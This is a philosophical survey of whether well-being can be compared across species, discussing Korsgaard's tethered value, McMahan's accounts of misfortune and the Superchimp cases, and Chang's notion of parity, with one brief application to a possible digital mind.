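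Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, objects to an earlier step. Two neighbours might each want to steal the other's poorly guarded belongings. Each can see that stealing makes sense for anyone in the other's position, but neither has any reason to help the other. Godfrey-Smith concludes that others can recognise my ends as good for someone in my situation without making them part of a good that we all share. He seems right that Korsgaard needs more than the bare idea of acting for reasons. If she can't supply it, her position is closer to relativism than she wants, and she can't explain why we should help the fox. But the objection doesn't undermine her claim about tethering, because the fox's pain could still be bad for the fox.

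### Functional and final good

A whetstone is good for a knife because it keeps the knife sharp, and a sharp knife cuts well. Korsgaard calls this a *functional* good. A *final* good is worth having or bringing about for its own sake, and a knife has none, because it has no point of view. She explains how final goods came into the world in four steps:

1. An organism, like a knife, has a function. Following Aristotle, Korsgaard takes this to be staying alive and reproducing, so rain is functionally good for a plant.
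2. A knife does not sharpen itself, but an organism looks after its own working condition, for example by turning food into new tissue.
3. An animal does this partly by perceiving the world and acting on what it perceives. This works only if what is functionally good for the animal tends to attract it and what is bad for it tends to repel it. Water has to seem inviting to a thirsty fox.
4. The fox therefore pursues its own functional goods as ends. The water is now good from the fox's own point of view, which makes it a final good.

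On this account, a creature's final good is its own well-functioning, which it experiences as going well or badly. Pleasure is mainly an animal's way of perceiving what is good for it, although enjoying the right things is also part of functioning well. Plants have only functional goods, so Korsgaard would deny that a cactus has the kind of good that Groll and Lott's argument requires. In *Natural Goodness, Rightness, and the Intersubjectivity of Reason* (2011), a reply to four critics, she says that functional goodness provides the material that a Kantian agent then endorses. She means this to let her do without values that things have in themselves.

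Ageing creates a difficulty for the first step. Most animals weaken and die even if nothing kills them, and this may help their species to adapt. If so, perhaps only the species maintains itself, and rain or water is not good for any individual. Korsgaard replies that functions exist from a point of view. On her view, a conscious animal has a self, a subject and agent that lasts over time. The animal's functional good is whatever supports that self, and ageing does not support it.

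Korsgaard's account looks circular, because she first explained final good as functional good that an animal pursues, and now uses the animal's point of view to decide what is functionally good. She answers that an organism acquires a new identity when it becomes conscious, so "good for me" now refers to the self. But she doesn't think the self's desires determine what is good for it. People crave salt and fat because their ancestors had to stock up for lean times, and she thinks satisfying the craving is often bad for them. Her answer is coherent, but it makes a creature's good depend on having a self, and she thinks some animals have more of a self than others.

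### Adam, Bella and the chocolate

Suppose that Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. Bella loves chocolate, so giving her some of Adam's would leave him with 5 units and her with 9. A utilitarian would make the transfer because it would raise the total from 12 to 14. Korsgaard says that the transfer would be better for Bella and worse for Adam, and that there is nothing more to say, because no one has all 14 units. The sum of what is good for each person need not be good for anyone.

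She supports this with a point about compensation in *On the Value of People and Animals*. If Adam gives up a small pleasure today for a larger one tomorrow, the larger pleasure makes up for the loss. If he gives it up so that Bella can have a larger one, nothing makes up for the loss, because Adam gets nothing in return and Bella has lost nothing. In *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, she notes that adding up different people's goods seems harmless when we can benefit a second person at no one's expense, and becomes a problem only when someone has to lose.

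Korsgaard accepts that, as a consequence of her claim, only changes that harm no one count as improvements, and we have no general duty to save five people rather than one. She agrees with the philosopher John Taurek, who suggested tossing a coin in such a case, so that all six would have an even chance of survival. She argues that we owe rescue to each person individually, and that choosing by numbers treats one life as a replacement for another. Many people will find this too much to accept for the sake of a theory of value.

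Utilitarians may not have to give up adding people's good together, because sums can matter even when they belong to no one. Suppose a well is 5 miles from Adam's house and 9 miles from Bella's. The total of 14 miles isn't the distance from anyone's house, but a council that wants villagers to walk less overall has reason to care about it. A utilitarian can agree that each unit of happiness is good for someone, and add that we have more reason to act the more such units there are. Korsgaard can't reject this just because goodness is a relation. She also needs her moral claim that adding up people's good disrespects each of them.

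### Whether the argument proves too much

Adam and Bella are both human, so if tethering rules out a comparison between a man and a fox, it also rules out that comparison between two people. An argument from tethering against all comparisons of well-being would prove too much, because it would mean we could not say that a woman dying of thirst is worse off than a man enjoying his lunch.

Korsgaard avoids the result by separating comparison from addition. In her 2025 manuscript she says that saving Adam's life ordinarily does more for him than a piece of chocolate does for Bella, and that Adam has the greater claim on our help even if we could give chocolate to thousands of people instead. Her own example, in which Bella gains 3 units while Adam loses 1, requires such comparisons because the units must be the same for both. These comparisons are possible even if all value is value for someone,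 just as the well can be farther from Bella's house than from Adam's even though every distance is a distance from somewhere.

So tethering does not prove too much, but it also doesn't prove that well-being can't be compared between kinds. When Korsgaard compares the rescue with the chocolate, she assumes that the same things are good for everyone concerned, and good to the usual degree for creatures of their kind. That assumption often fails for a man and a fox. To reject comparisons of their lives, she needs a claim about their natures, which brings her closer to Setiya.

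She makes such a claim in *Précis of fellow creatures*, her summary of the book. People often think human lives are better because they contain art, music and science. Korsgaard replies that these things aren't good for animals that can't appreciate them, so those animals' lives are no worse for lacking them. That seems true, but a human life could still be better for having them. Someone with no ear for opera may lose nothing by staying at home, but a friend who loves opera and goes still has a better evening.

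Korsgaard allows some comparisons between species, because food and water are good for people and dogs alike and one creature may have better access to them than another. But she argues that a human life would not be better for a dog, partly because a dog changed enough to benefit from one would no longer be the same individual. Her refusal to compare whole lives therefore rests on what each kind can enjoy, and her claim that all value is value for someone adds little support.

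### A world with one blob-fish

Joe Saunders, in his review of *Fellow Creatures*, imagines a world whose only inhabitant is a blob-fish. On Korsgaard's view, that world and ours are each better for their own inhabitants, and neither is simply better. She thinks the same of any two scenarios that have no creatures in common. Saunders finds this implausible, because our world has more individuals, species and diversity, and it has human beings.

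Some of these reasons are not about well-being. A world with many species could be more interesting to contemplate even if none of its inhabitants lived better than the blob-fish. In *On Having a Good* (2014), Korsgaard raises a case that is harder to dismiss. She acknowledges that a world full of happy people and animals seems better than a world full of miserable ones, even if no individual lives in both.

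Her 2025 manuscript contains her fullest answer. She imagines two worlds. In one, the population suits the available resources, and everyone who wants work has it. In the other, too many people fight over too little food and water, tyrannies flourish, and the climate is collapsing. She says we can't compare them simply as two imaginary worlds, but we can ask which of them someone able to create worlds should choose. A creator would owe it to "whoever gets created" to make the world as good as possible for them, and the prosperous world is better for whoever gets created, although different people would fit that description in each world.

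Korsgaard gives the same answer about future generations. Our climate policies may affect which people are born, but we can still owe a habitable planet to whoever lives on it. Her answer also doesn't permit a creator to destroy the miserable world and replace it with the happy one, because many people in the miserable world would die sooner and nobody would be better off.

This is a plausible way to rank the happy world above the miserable one, but it does not help with the blob-fish. On a suitable stretch of seabed, a lone blob-fish may be as well off as any blob-fish can be, and its creator would then have given it everything a creator owes. To say that the creator should have made our world instead, Korsgaard would have to compare well-being between kinds and judge that human beings fare better in our world than the blob-fish does in its own. She can make that comparison and agree with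 Saunders, or refuse to make it and leave the two worlds unranked.

### Selves that are more or less unified

Korsgaard does compare kinds in one respect. She argues in *Animal Selves and the Good* that an animal's self is more unified the more its experience at one time shapes how it sees the world and acts at another. A dog that is often beaten becomes fearful or aggressive, even if it remembers no particular beating. Animals also learn their way around, make friends and return each night to the burrow they chose. The more an animal's experiences build on one another in this way, the more sense it makes to say that the animal has a good or bad life, and not just a string of good and bad moments.

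Korsgaard thinks something can be good for you only to the extent that there is a unified "you". An animal without much of a continuing self therefore has less to lose by dying. She is less sure about pain. An isolated pain that affects nothing else in an animal's life might be less bad for it, but some animals may suffer more than we would because they can't tell that the pain will soon be over. If we had to choose, these differences might justify saving a human being before an animal with a less connected identity. She says in a footnote that she is ambivalent about the whole conclusion.

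On Korsgaard's view, the human being is still no more important than the animal. She believes that every creature for whom things can be good or bad has what Kant called dignity, a value that has no equivalent, and that no creature can have more of it than another. Utilitarians count a dog's pain equally with an equal human pain, but they may predict that a whipping would hurt a person more because it would also humiliate her. Korsgaard can likewise say that a trout's death matters less to the trout than a woman's death does to the woman, without saying that the trout matters less.

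But that statement does rank two losses across kinds, which Setiya's argument rules out. Korsgaard is more guarded in *Fellow Creatures*. She considers the thought that a rabbit's life may be less important to the rabbit than yours is to you, and answers that the rabbit's life still contains everything that can ever be good for her, except perhaps the lives of her young. She finds "something imponderable about these comparisons". Her position is puzzling because she is willing, at least tentatively, to compare how much different creatures' lives matter to them, but not how good those lives are.

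It is hard to compare what two creatures lose in dying without comparing how good their lives would be. Suppose that a creature's loss in dying is *u* × *g*, where *g* is how good the rest of its life would be and *u*, between 0 and 1, is how unified its self is. Let *u* be 1 for a woman and 0.5 for a rabbit (the figures are invented). If the rest of each life would be equally good, the woman loses twice as much. If the rest of the rabbit's life would be three times as good as the rest of hers, the rabbit loses more. We can't rule out that second case, absurd as it may sound, without comparing the quality of the two lives.

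For a creature with almost no self, *u* is close to 0, so the loss is small unless the rest of its life would be extraordinarily good. Korsgaard can probably say that such a creature loses less by dying than a woman does. Rabbits, foxes and whales learn, remember and form attachments, so their selves are too substantial for this argument to apply, and we can't work out which of them would lose more by dying from degrees of unity alone.

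## Misfortune, species norms and creatures with unusual capacities

Most people would say that a contented dog has a good life for a dog, and they don't pity it for lacking a career or an interest in novels. But they would think a human adult very badly off if she had no more well-being than the dog. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan explains this by distinguishing an individual's *level* of well-being, which is how much it has, from its *fortune*, which is how that level compares with a standard that suits the individual. On this account, the woman is unfortunate and the dog is not, even though they have the same level of well-being.

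Suppose the dog and the woman are both at level 10, and the standard is 12 for the dog and 100 for the woman (all the figures in this section are invented). The dog is close to its standard and the woman is far below hers. McMahan can say this only if level 10 is the same amount of well-being in both lives. So on his view fortune is relative, much as Aristotelians think flourishing is, but it depends on a single scale of well-being, on which a thriving human is higher than a thriving dog.

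Setiya denies that there is any such scale, and McMahan assumes there is one without arguing for it. McMahan thinks an individual's cognitive and emotional capacities limit the level it can reach, so a creature incapable of deep relationships, creative work or aesthetic pleasure can't reach the highest levels. Still, McMahan's distinction weakens the case for Setiya's view. If pity is a response to misfortune, it would be odd to pity a flourishing carp for not being a whale even if the carp's level were much lower, so the oddness is little evidence that neither is better off. McMahan notes that we don't think ourselves unfortunate for not being gods, though McTaggart reportedly pitied his cat for not being a person.

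McMahan needed the distinction for a problem about justice. Many people think that those who are badly off have a special claim to help. Every mouse would have such a claim if being badly off meant having a low level of well-being, but a contented mouse would have none if it meant being unfortunate. The difficult case is a human being whose cognitive capacities, from birth, are comparable to those of some animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* defines a similar category, "radical cognitive disability", by stipulation and does not assume that any particular person belongs to it. According to common sense, such a person would be unfortunate in a way that a dog is not. McMahan tries four standards of fortune, partly to see whether any of them supports that judgment.

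### The norm for the species

The simplest standard for misfortune, the average well-being of a creature's species, fails because averages change. At times in the past nearly all human lives were short and harsh, and we want to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate then. That could not be true if each person were judged against the average of the day. McMahan therefore defines the *Species Norm Account* in terms of capacities, so that a being is unfortunate if its level of well-being is far below the higher levels that the capacities characteristic of its species make possible. On this account a person with a radical cognitive disability is unfortunate, but a dog with the same capacities and level of well-being is not.

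Infants with anencephaly, who lack cerebral hemispheres and are never conscious, fall further below the human norm than anyone else. McMahan thinks they can't be badly off, any more than a plant can, because they have no capacity for well-being. A defender of the species-norm account can restrict it to beings that have that capacity.

McMahan imagines a chimpanzee, the Superchimp, that scientists have genetically engineered to have the cognitive and emotional capacities of a typical ten-year-old child. After it has used these capacities for some years, a brain injury leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. (In a variant, it keeps its capacities but someone drugs it continuously, with the same effect on its mental life.) On the Species Norm Account, the injured Superchimp is no more unfortunate than its companions. McMahan thinks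 it clearly is, because we would call a child's state tragic after a similar loss. In a passage from *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), quoted in Grau's *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (2015), he argues that if the child and the Superchimp have fallen from the same level to the same lower level, either both are unfortunate or neither is.

In a second version of the story, the Superchimps can pass on their capacities. Scientists create a number of them when chimpanzees are endangered. The Superchimps breed with the other chimpanzees, and those with enhanced capacities eventually outnumber those with ordinary ones. This changes the species norm. The ordinary chimpanzees live as before, but on the Species Norm Account they have become unfortunate, which McMahan finds absurd. He doesn't think a defender of the account can avoid this conclusion by calling the Superchimps a new species. If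 a large heritable improvement in cognition could create a new species, so could an equally large heritable decline, and people with some genetic disabilities would no longer count as human.

The second version is a problem only if the species norm depends on how many members fit it. Thompson's natural-historical judgments don't depend on this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who base moral status on species norms don't mean statistical norms either. On this reading, ordinary chimpanzees need not become unfortunate when Superchimps outnumber them. But after a thousand generations it would be hard to deny that the chimpanzee's way of life had changed or divided into two, and Thompson's theory gives us little help in choosing between such descriptions, as we saw with the tuskless elephants.

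The first version does not depend on numbers, because one Superchimp doesn't change the norm on any reading. Thompson could say that the injured Superchimp is a sound chimpanzee, apart from the damage to its brain. This seems true, but the swift deer in the trap was sound too. The Superchimp's fortune depends on how much it has lost, which we can't learn from the norm for chimpanzees.

### What the individual might have been

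People sometimes explain why a cognitive disability is a misfortune by saying that the person could have been born without it, whereas no dog could have been born with a typical human mind. McMahan develops this idea into the *Individual Possibility Account*. On this account, a being's fortune depends on how its well-being compares with the levels it could have reached with the highest capacities it might in principle have had from birth. Species matters only because it limits those possible capacities.

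This account also distinguishes the person from the dog, but it makes fortune depend on difficult facts about identity. If an accident in the womb caused a woman's disability, she could have been born without it. If her genes caused it, perhaps she could not have been, because an embryo with sufficiently different genes might have become someone else. Two women with the same capacities and equally good lives could therefore differ in fortune only because their disabilities had different causes.

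A defender might reply that gene therapy could in principle have given either woman typical capacities without replacing her with someone else. McMahan answers that, by the same reasoning, all dogs would be unfortunate, because a similar therapy could have turned any of them into something like a Superchimp. The rest of us would be unfortunate too, since such therapy could presumably have improved our minds.

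### Peak capacity

McMahan next looks for a standard in the individual's own capacities. He imagines three people whose well-being is at about the level of a contented dog's. Bertrand Russell and a man with far more modest abilities have each fallen to that level after a stroke, while the third person has a radical cognitive disability and has always lived at it. The Species Norm Account implies that they are equally unfortunate, since all three are human and at the same level. McMahan thinks Russell is the most unfortunate and the third person the least.

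Their present capacities can't explain the difference, because Russell may now be doing as well as his damaged brain allows. McMahan's *Peak Capacity Account* therefore compares a being's level with the levels open to it when its capacities were at their highest. Suppose all three people are at level 10, and their peak capacities made possible levels of up to 100, 50 and 12. They fall short by 90, 40 and 2, which matches McMahan's ranking. The account also explains why the injured Superchimp is unfortunate. McMahan accepts its surprising implication that a treatment that raised the third person's capacities but not her level would make her fortune worse.

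The account fails for an infant whose brain injury stops all further mental development. The infant has never had higher capacities than it has now, so it may always do well by the standard of its own peak. Yet most people think it has suffered a terrible misfortune and that its condition will be pitiable as it grows up.

### Native potential

To include the injured infant, McMahan extends the standard to the highest capacities that a being has achieved or "natively had the potential to achieve". He calls this the *Native Potential Account*, and in *The Ethics of Killing* he defends a version called the Intrinsic Potential Account. He considers it more plausible than its rivals but raises four objections and admits he can't answer all of them.

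McMahan revises the account in response to two of the objections. Suppose the injured infant could have grown up to have Russell's abilities. It now falls as far below its potential as Russell falls below his, but McMahan thinks Russell is worse off, because losing a capacity is worse than losing only the potential for it. He therefore gives more weight to lost capacity. Let *w* be a being's level, *C* the highest level its capacities have ever made possible, and *P* the highest level its potential would have made possible. One simple way to express his revision is to measure misfortune as *a*(*C* − *w*) + *b*(*P* − *w*), with *a* greater than *b*. If the infant is at level 10 and its capacities never allowed more than 12, its misfortune is 2*a* + 90*b*, while Russell's is 90*a* + 90*b*.

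The other revision concerns healthy infants, who are also far below their potential but are not unfortunate. McMahan replies that a healthy infant has not yet had the chance to realise its potential. Unrealised potential is a misfortune only if the being has lost that potential, like the injured infant, or has failed to develop it when it could have, as may happen to a child without schooling.

A third objection compares the injured infant with one who was born with a similar disability and never had the potential for more. On the Native Potential Account, only the injured infant is unfortunate. McMahan admits that this seems arbitrary when we picture the two side by side, but suggests that we are forgetting their histories. If doctors could give only one of them typical capacities, he thinks it would be more important to repair the injured brain than to enhance the other. Someone who doesn't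 share that intuition has little reason to accept his answer.

McMahan has no answer to the fourth objection, which is that we don't know what counts as native potential. Even a healthy child needs care and education to develop, so potential can't be only what would emerge without help. But if it includes everything that outside help could produce, a technology for enhancing brains would give dogs the potential for human minds and make them all unfortunate. McMahan would like to count only potential that is already present in the brain. He observes that if eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that some people born blind had the potential to see. Some drugs improve thinking by supplying a chemical the brain lacks, and this seems to awaken a potential that was already there. It is hard to say why growing new brain tissue, or grafting it from another brain, would be different.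 McMahan proceeds on the assumption that someone can solve the problem.

Ross (2020), in *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, presses this objection with another version of the Superchimp. A newborn chimpanzee receives the gene therapy, but a brain injury undoes the effect a few months later, before the new capacities have developed. If the potential from the therapy isn't native, this chimpanzee is no more unfortunate than any other, although a human infant with a similar injury is unfortunate. McMahan would then be treating two equal losses differently, which is what he criticised in the Species Norm Account. If the potential is native, native potential can come from outside, and it becomes harder to explain why a dog that could receive the same therapy lacks native potential. Ross concludes that potential should not be used to decide who is unfortunate.

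The Native Potential Account also conflicts with the common-sense view, which McMahan set out to examine, that people with radical cognitive disabilities are unfortunate. On this account, such a person is not unfortunate if she does well by the standard of her own capacities, and McMahan doubts that the common-sense view can survive. Smolkin (2018) argues in *Overall Lifelong Fortune* that the account fails, and Ross discusses two people from Smolkin's work. Connor was born with a cognitive disability and has fulfilled most of his limited potential. Abigail has wasted many of her above-average abilities but still has far more well-being than Connor. On McMahan's account, Connor is fortunate and Abigail is not, so if help should go to the unfortunate, Abigail has the stronger claim to it.

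Ross compares this to judging people's wealth by the standard of their postcode. Raquel earns £9,000 a year in a very poor area and Derek earns £90,000 in a very rich one, so Raquel counts as well off and Derek as badly off. Saying that this method wasn't designed to compare people from different postcodes doesn't defend it, because we wanted to know which of the two needed help.

McMahan has a common scale, so he could say that Connor is at a lower level than Abigail. But he based claims to help on fortune rather than level so that mice would have no claim to compensation for their low level. If he now says that Connor's low level gives Connor a claim, he needs to explain why a mouse's low level does not.

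### Species as one comparison among several

Grau thinks McMahan gave up the species norm too quickly. Someone can believe that falling below the norm for one's species is a misfortune without believing it is the only kind. On Grau's hybrid view, the injured Superchimp is deprived by the standard of what it could once do, but not by the standard for chimpanzees. The injured child is deprived by both standards, and Grau is inclined to think this makes the child worse off. The first Superchimp story therefore doesn't refute the hybrid view.

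Grau also accepts the result that McMahan finds absurd in the second story. If human beings became far more intelligent, and a child were born with what is now ordinary intelligence, he thinks we could reasonably call the child's condition a tragic deprivation. That description would seem absurd only if we regarded the others as a different kind, "Superhumans", and the child as a human of the old sort.

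McMahan agrees that other people can affect a person's fortune. In his 1996 article he imagines someone who wakes to find that everyone else's mental powers have greatly increased overnight. She is unfortunate, partly because others will leave her behind and partly because she measures herself against them. If she lived in a small colony on a distant planet, and only the people on Earth had changed, she would probably not think herself unfortunate. McMahan concludes that the relevant comparison group is usually one the person identifies with, rather than a natural kind. Chimpanzees don't identify with groups in this way, so comparison with Superchimps doesn't make ordinary chimpanzees unfortunate.

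*The Ethics of Killing* allows comparisons with a person's nation, social class and peers. Grau asks why it should not also allow comparisons with the human species, since people identify with it, as when they answer a nationalist by saying that we are all human beings. McMahan could reply that a person with a radical cognitive disability doesn't identify with any group. But family and friends can identify with her, and Grau thinks that belonging to a kind can matter even for someone who lacks many of its typical abilities. *Our Fellow Creatures* (McMahan 2005) defends moral individualism, on which membership in the human species is not enough to give someone a higher moral status than any animal. Grau makes a reasonable case for counting species among the relevant comparisons, but it leaves open how much weight species should have when the comparisons give different results, as they do for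 the injured Superchimp.

Ross raises a difficulty for any species comparison that depends on numbers, using an example adapted from Shelly Kagan. Explorers discover dogs on Mars that have the minds of persons and outnumber the dogs on Earth. A week later, an infection the explorers brought kills every Martian dog. If the average for all dogs sets the standard, the dogs on Earth become unfortunate and then fortunate again within a week, although nothing in their lives has changed. Grau can avoid this by treating the Martian dogs as a different kind, but he must then explain when a difference in capacities makes a difference in kind.

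### Kittay's objections

The philosopher Eva Kittay rejects McMahan's claim that it is arbitrary to treat the child and the Superchimp differently. As Ross reports, she imagines a boy, Barry, who can run as fast as a cougar because of a drug he received as an infant. An accident later slows him to the speed of a very good human sprinter. This is good for Barry, because race organisers had barred him and will now let him compete. A cougar that became equally slow could no longer hunt. Kittay asks why, if species can affect how bad it is to lose speed, it can't also affect how bad it is to lose cognitive capacities.

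Ross answers that the cougar's loss is worse because of its way of life, not its species. A zoo cougar, which doesn't need to hunt, would lose much less. This is a good reply if an animal's fortune depends on what actually happens to it, though Lott would say the captive cougar was already missing part of its good.

Kittay also doubts that the Superchimp was better off before its injury. With a child's mind and a chimpanzee's body, it would have belonged with neither people nor chimpanzees. The injury at least lets it live a normal chimpanzee life, whereas the injured child can't live a typical human one. Ross replies that McMahan's story assumes that the Superchimp's well-being falls. That is a fair reading of the story, but Kittay has found a gap in McMahan's standards. McMahan infers the levels of well-being open to a creature from its mental capacities, but a creature with great capacities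 may need company that it can't find.

She also objects more broadly to how these arguments treat people with severe cognitive disabilities. She questions whether there is reason to think that any human being has capacities as limited as McMahan supposes. He replies that some people very probably do, because mental development is gradual and can stop at any stage. Even if he is right, it is hard to tell who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that observers tend to underestimate people with cognitive disabilities, and that relatives and carers often come to recognise interests and moods in someone who at first seemed unresponsive. McMahan's last two standards require us to know a person's capacities or potential, so if we misjudged these, we would misjudge the person's fortune too.

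Kittay and other disability scholars add that philosophers who stipulate a category will still cause hurt, because readers will take the words to refer to real people. Some critics find the comparisons with animals offensive and unnecessary. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) acknowledges that his questions can be painful for people with disabilities and their families, and that raising them could lead to worse treatment. Someone had asked him what his work could achieve beyond promoting an "ethics of exclusion". He answers that philosophers first made these comparisons to improve the treatment of animals, by relying on the common belief that people with such disabilities are inviolable.

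The objection gives a reason to test the four standards on other cases where possible, but it doesn't show that any of them is false. The distinction between level and fortune requires only the cases of the dog and the woman.

### A being above the norm and a being without one

Suppose that scientists engineer an ape from an embryo so that its capacities make possible levels of up to 60, while those of ordinary chimpanzees make possible levels of up to 15. A second being has the same capacities as the ape but belongs to no kind with a settled way of life. It might be a unique organism from a laboratory or, depending on how such a mind would come to have a kind, a digital mind. The four standards give these answers:

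| Standard | Ape at level 30 | Being of no settled kind at level 30 | Either being at level 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species norm | fortunate | no answer | fortunate for the ape, no answer for the other |
| Individual possibility | unfortunate | unfortunate | no answer without a limit on what it could have been |
| Peak capacity | unfortunate | unfortunate | not unfortunate |
| Native potential | unfortunate | unfortunate | not unfortunate, unless possible upgrades count as native potential |

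At level 30 the ape has twice the well-being of the best-off ordinary chimpanzee, so it is extremely fortunate by the species norm, even though it has only half of what its own capacities allow. McMahan also suggests that if a dog's natural good is to be just as dogs normally are, a dog with human intelligence might count as a monster rather than an unusually lucky dog. On Grau's hybrid view, the ape is fortunate for a chimpanzee and unfortunate by the standard of its own capacities. The second being has no species norm, so its fortune can be judged only against its own capacities.

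At level 55 both beings are close to the best their present capacities allow. The Individual Possibility Account still yields no answer, because they might have had greater capacities from birth, and there is no obvious limit on how much greater the capacities of a being without a species could have been. The Native Potential Account has the problem McMahan left unsolved. It is hard to say which changes to a human brain would awaken a potential and which would add something new. It would be harder for a being whose makers could keep extending its mind, because it has no natural course of development to guide us.

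Only the Peak Capacity Account gives a definite answer in every column, but it still has the flaw shown by the case of the injured infant. If the makers of a mind stopped its development early, the mind would count as fortunate as long as it did well relative to the limited capacities it had developed.

On that account, a being can also be unfortunate when its well-being is very high. Suppose a mind lives at level 200 but has capacities that would allow it to reach 1,000, while no human can rise above 100. It has at least twice the well-being of any human and twenty times that of the contented dog at level 10. But it has only a fifth of the well-being it could have, while the dog has most of what a dog can have. If help should go first to the unfortunate, this mind has a stronger claim to it than the dog.

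## Incomparable, incommensurable or on a par

Setiya rejects McMahan's assumption of a single scale of well-being, and likens asking whether a flourishing whale is better off than a flourishing carp to asking whether an argument is stronger than a bridge. The second question has no answer because strength means different things for arguments and bridges. But a comparison can fail for other reasons, even when both things have the quality being compared. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo were both creative, but it is hard to say who was more so.

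In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, Ruth Chang distinguishes two words that philosophers often use interchangeably. Things are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both, and *incomparable* if we can't compare them at all. We can rank things without a common unit, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Kraut's higher-order goods are incommensurable with the oyster's pleasures, but he ranks the goods above the pleasures, so the two are comparable.

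Someone who says there is no answer to whether a thriving whale or a thriving woman is better off might mean any of four things:

- No respect of comparison applies to both lives.
- Well-being applies to both lives, but they are incomparable: neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them.
- The lives are on a par, which means that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.
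- It is vague which life is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

All four differ from Browning's view of her otters, on which there is an answer that we may not know.

### Whether one value covers both lives

Mozart can be better than Michelangelo only in some respect, such as creativity, chess or spelling. Chang calls this respect the *covering value*, and it has to apply to both of the things compared. The pleasure of eating applies to cheesecake and cheddar, but not to chalk. A fried egg and the number nine can't be compared by how beautiful they sound, because neither is the sort of thing that can sound beautiful. Chang calls such pairs *noncomparable*. On her definition, two things are incomparable only if the covering value applies to both and still no comparison holds.

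Setiya's example of the argument and the bridge is a case of noncomparability. A bridge is strong if it bears heavy loads and an argument is strong if it supports its conclusion well, but no general property of strength covers both. If flourishing is similar, there is the flourishing of whales and the flourishing of carp, but no flourishing in general. A kind-relative account supports noncomparability more directly than it supports the other three claims, because Setiya's premise that no further standard applies to every kind amounts to denying that there is a covering value.

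A critic might try to supply a covering value. Chang allows a covering value to be just a list of relevant considerations. For example, we can compare careers by their "goodness as a career" and mean only their pay, their interest and the time they leave for family life. A critic could similarly list diving, calling to other whales, friendship and reasoning. The kind-relative theorist can answer that a list helps only if everything on it counts in both lives, and reasoning is no part of a whale's good. A shorter list that included freedom from severe pain would fit both lives better, since this seems to be good for any creature that can feel pain. So there may be a covering value for part of each life but none for the lives as a whole, which is a more modest conclusion than Setiya's.

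It is also doubtful that "well off" works like "strong". It may work more like Geach's example of "the square of". The squares of 2 and 3 are 4 and 9, which we can rank. Kind-relativity alone doesn't rule out similarly ranking how well off a whale and a carp are.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz uses a test to show that two options can fail to be equally good even though neither is better. If there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other, the two are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

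Ronald de Sousa had used similar reasoning in 1974, before Raz, and a version about preferences dates from the 1950s. Chang calls it the small-improvement argument. Applied to a thriving whale and a thriving woman, it runs as follows:

1. Neither the whale's life nor the woman's life is better.
2. The woman's life would be slightly better if her knee stopped aching in cold weather.
3. Even then, her life would not be better than the whale's.
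4. So the two lives are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If two planks are the same length, a plank a millimetre longer than one of them is longer than both.

Donald Regan objects that we can't be sure of judgments like the first premise. Very different things are hard to compare, so perhaps we should conclude only that we don't know which is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies by describing someone who tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea. She can know that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee, because she is the authority on how drinks taste to her. This reply doesn't help with the whale and the woman, since nobody has lived both lives.

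Chang has another reply that doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. Suppose that one extra fish could never turn a whale's life from worse than the woman's into better than hers. Start with a starving whale, whose life is clearly worse than hers, and add fish one at a time until its life is clearly better. Some whale life in between must be neither better nor worse than hers. If that life were exactly as good as hers, half a fish more would make it better and half a fish less would make it worse. One fish would then turn a worse life into a better one, which we supposed it couldn't. So that life is neither better than hers, nor worse, nor equally good.

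Setiya can't use either version of the argument. The second assumes that some whale lives are clearly worse than the woman's and others clearly better, which he denies. The first version's opening premise is doubtful if no value covers both lives, just as it is odd to say that an argument is neither stronger nor weaker than a bridge. The small-improvement argument is for people who think that the whale and the woman share a covering value and want to know how they compare on it. Even they may reject the argument, because some philosophers hold that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things is at least as good as the other.

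### Notable and nominal lives

Most philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument have concluded that the two options are incomparable. Chang thinks this is a mistake. She imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, although they work in different arts. She calls Mozart a *notable*, or exceptionally fine, example of creativity and Talentlessi a *nominal*, or exceptionally poor, one. If the difference between music and sculpture made Mozart incomparable with Michelangelo, it would make him incomparable with Talentlessi too.

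Now suppose there is a sequence of sculptors, starting with Talentlessi, in which each is slightly better than the last in one respect, such as skill with a chisel, until we reach one as creative as Michelangelo. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the sequence, including Michelangelo. If he is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them, which she calls being *on a par*. She compares it to a distance without a direction. London and Glasgow are 345 miles apart by air, whichever city you start from.

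The argument seems to apply to lives of different kinds. A whale with a superb life seems clearly better off than a man who is alone, in constant pain and without hope of recovery. If it is, well-being applies to both lives, and at least one human life is comparable with a whale life. We can then imagine the man's life improving in small steps, such as a little less pain or a new friend, until he is thriving. If his life remains comparable with the whale's after each step, the thriving man is comparable with the thriving whale, though they may only be on a par.

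The kind-relative theorist can reply that a notable example is certain to be better than a nominal one only when both are examples of the *same* value. A very strong argument isn't stronger than a very weak bridge, because the two kinds of strength are different. So Chang's reasoning can't show that whales and human beings share a covering value unless we already accept that the whale is better off than the man. This is a fair objection to the argument, but it doesn't weaken the judgment that the whale is better off, because that judgment rests partly on the man's pain, which would be bad for a whale as well.

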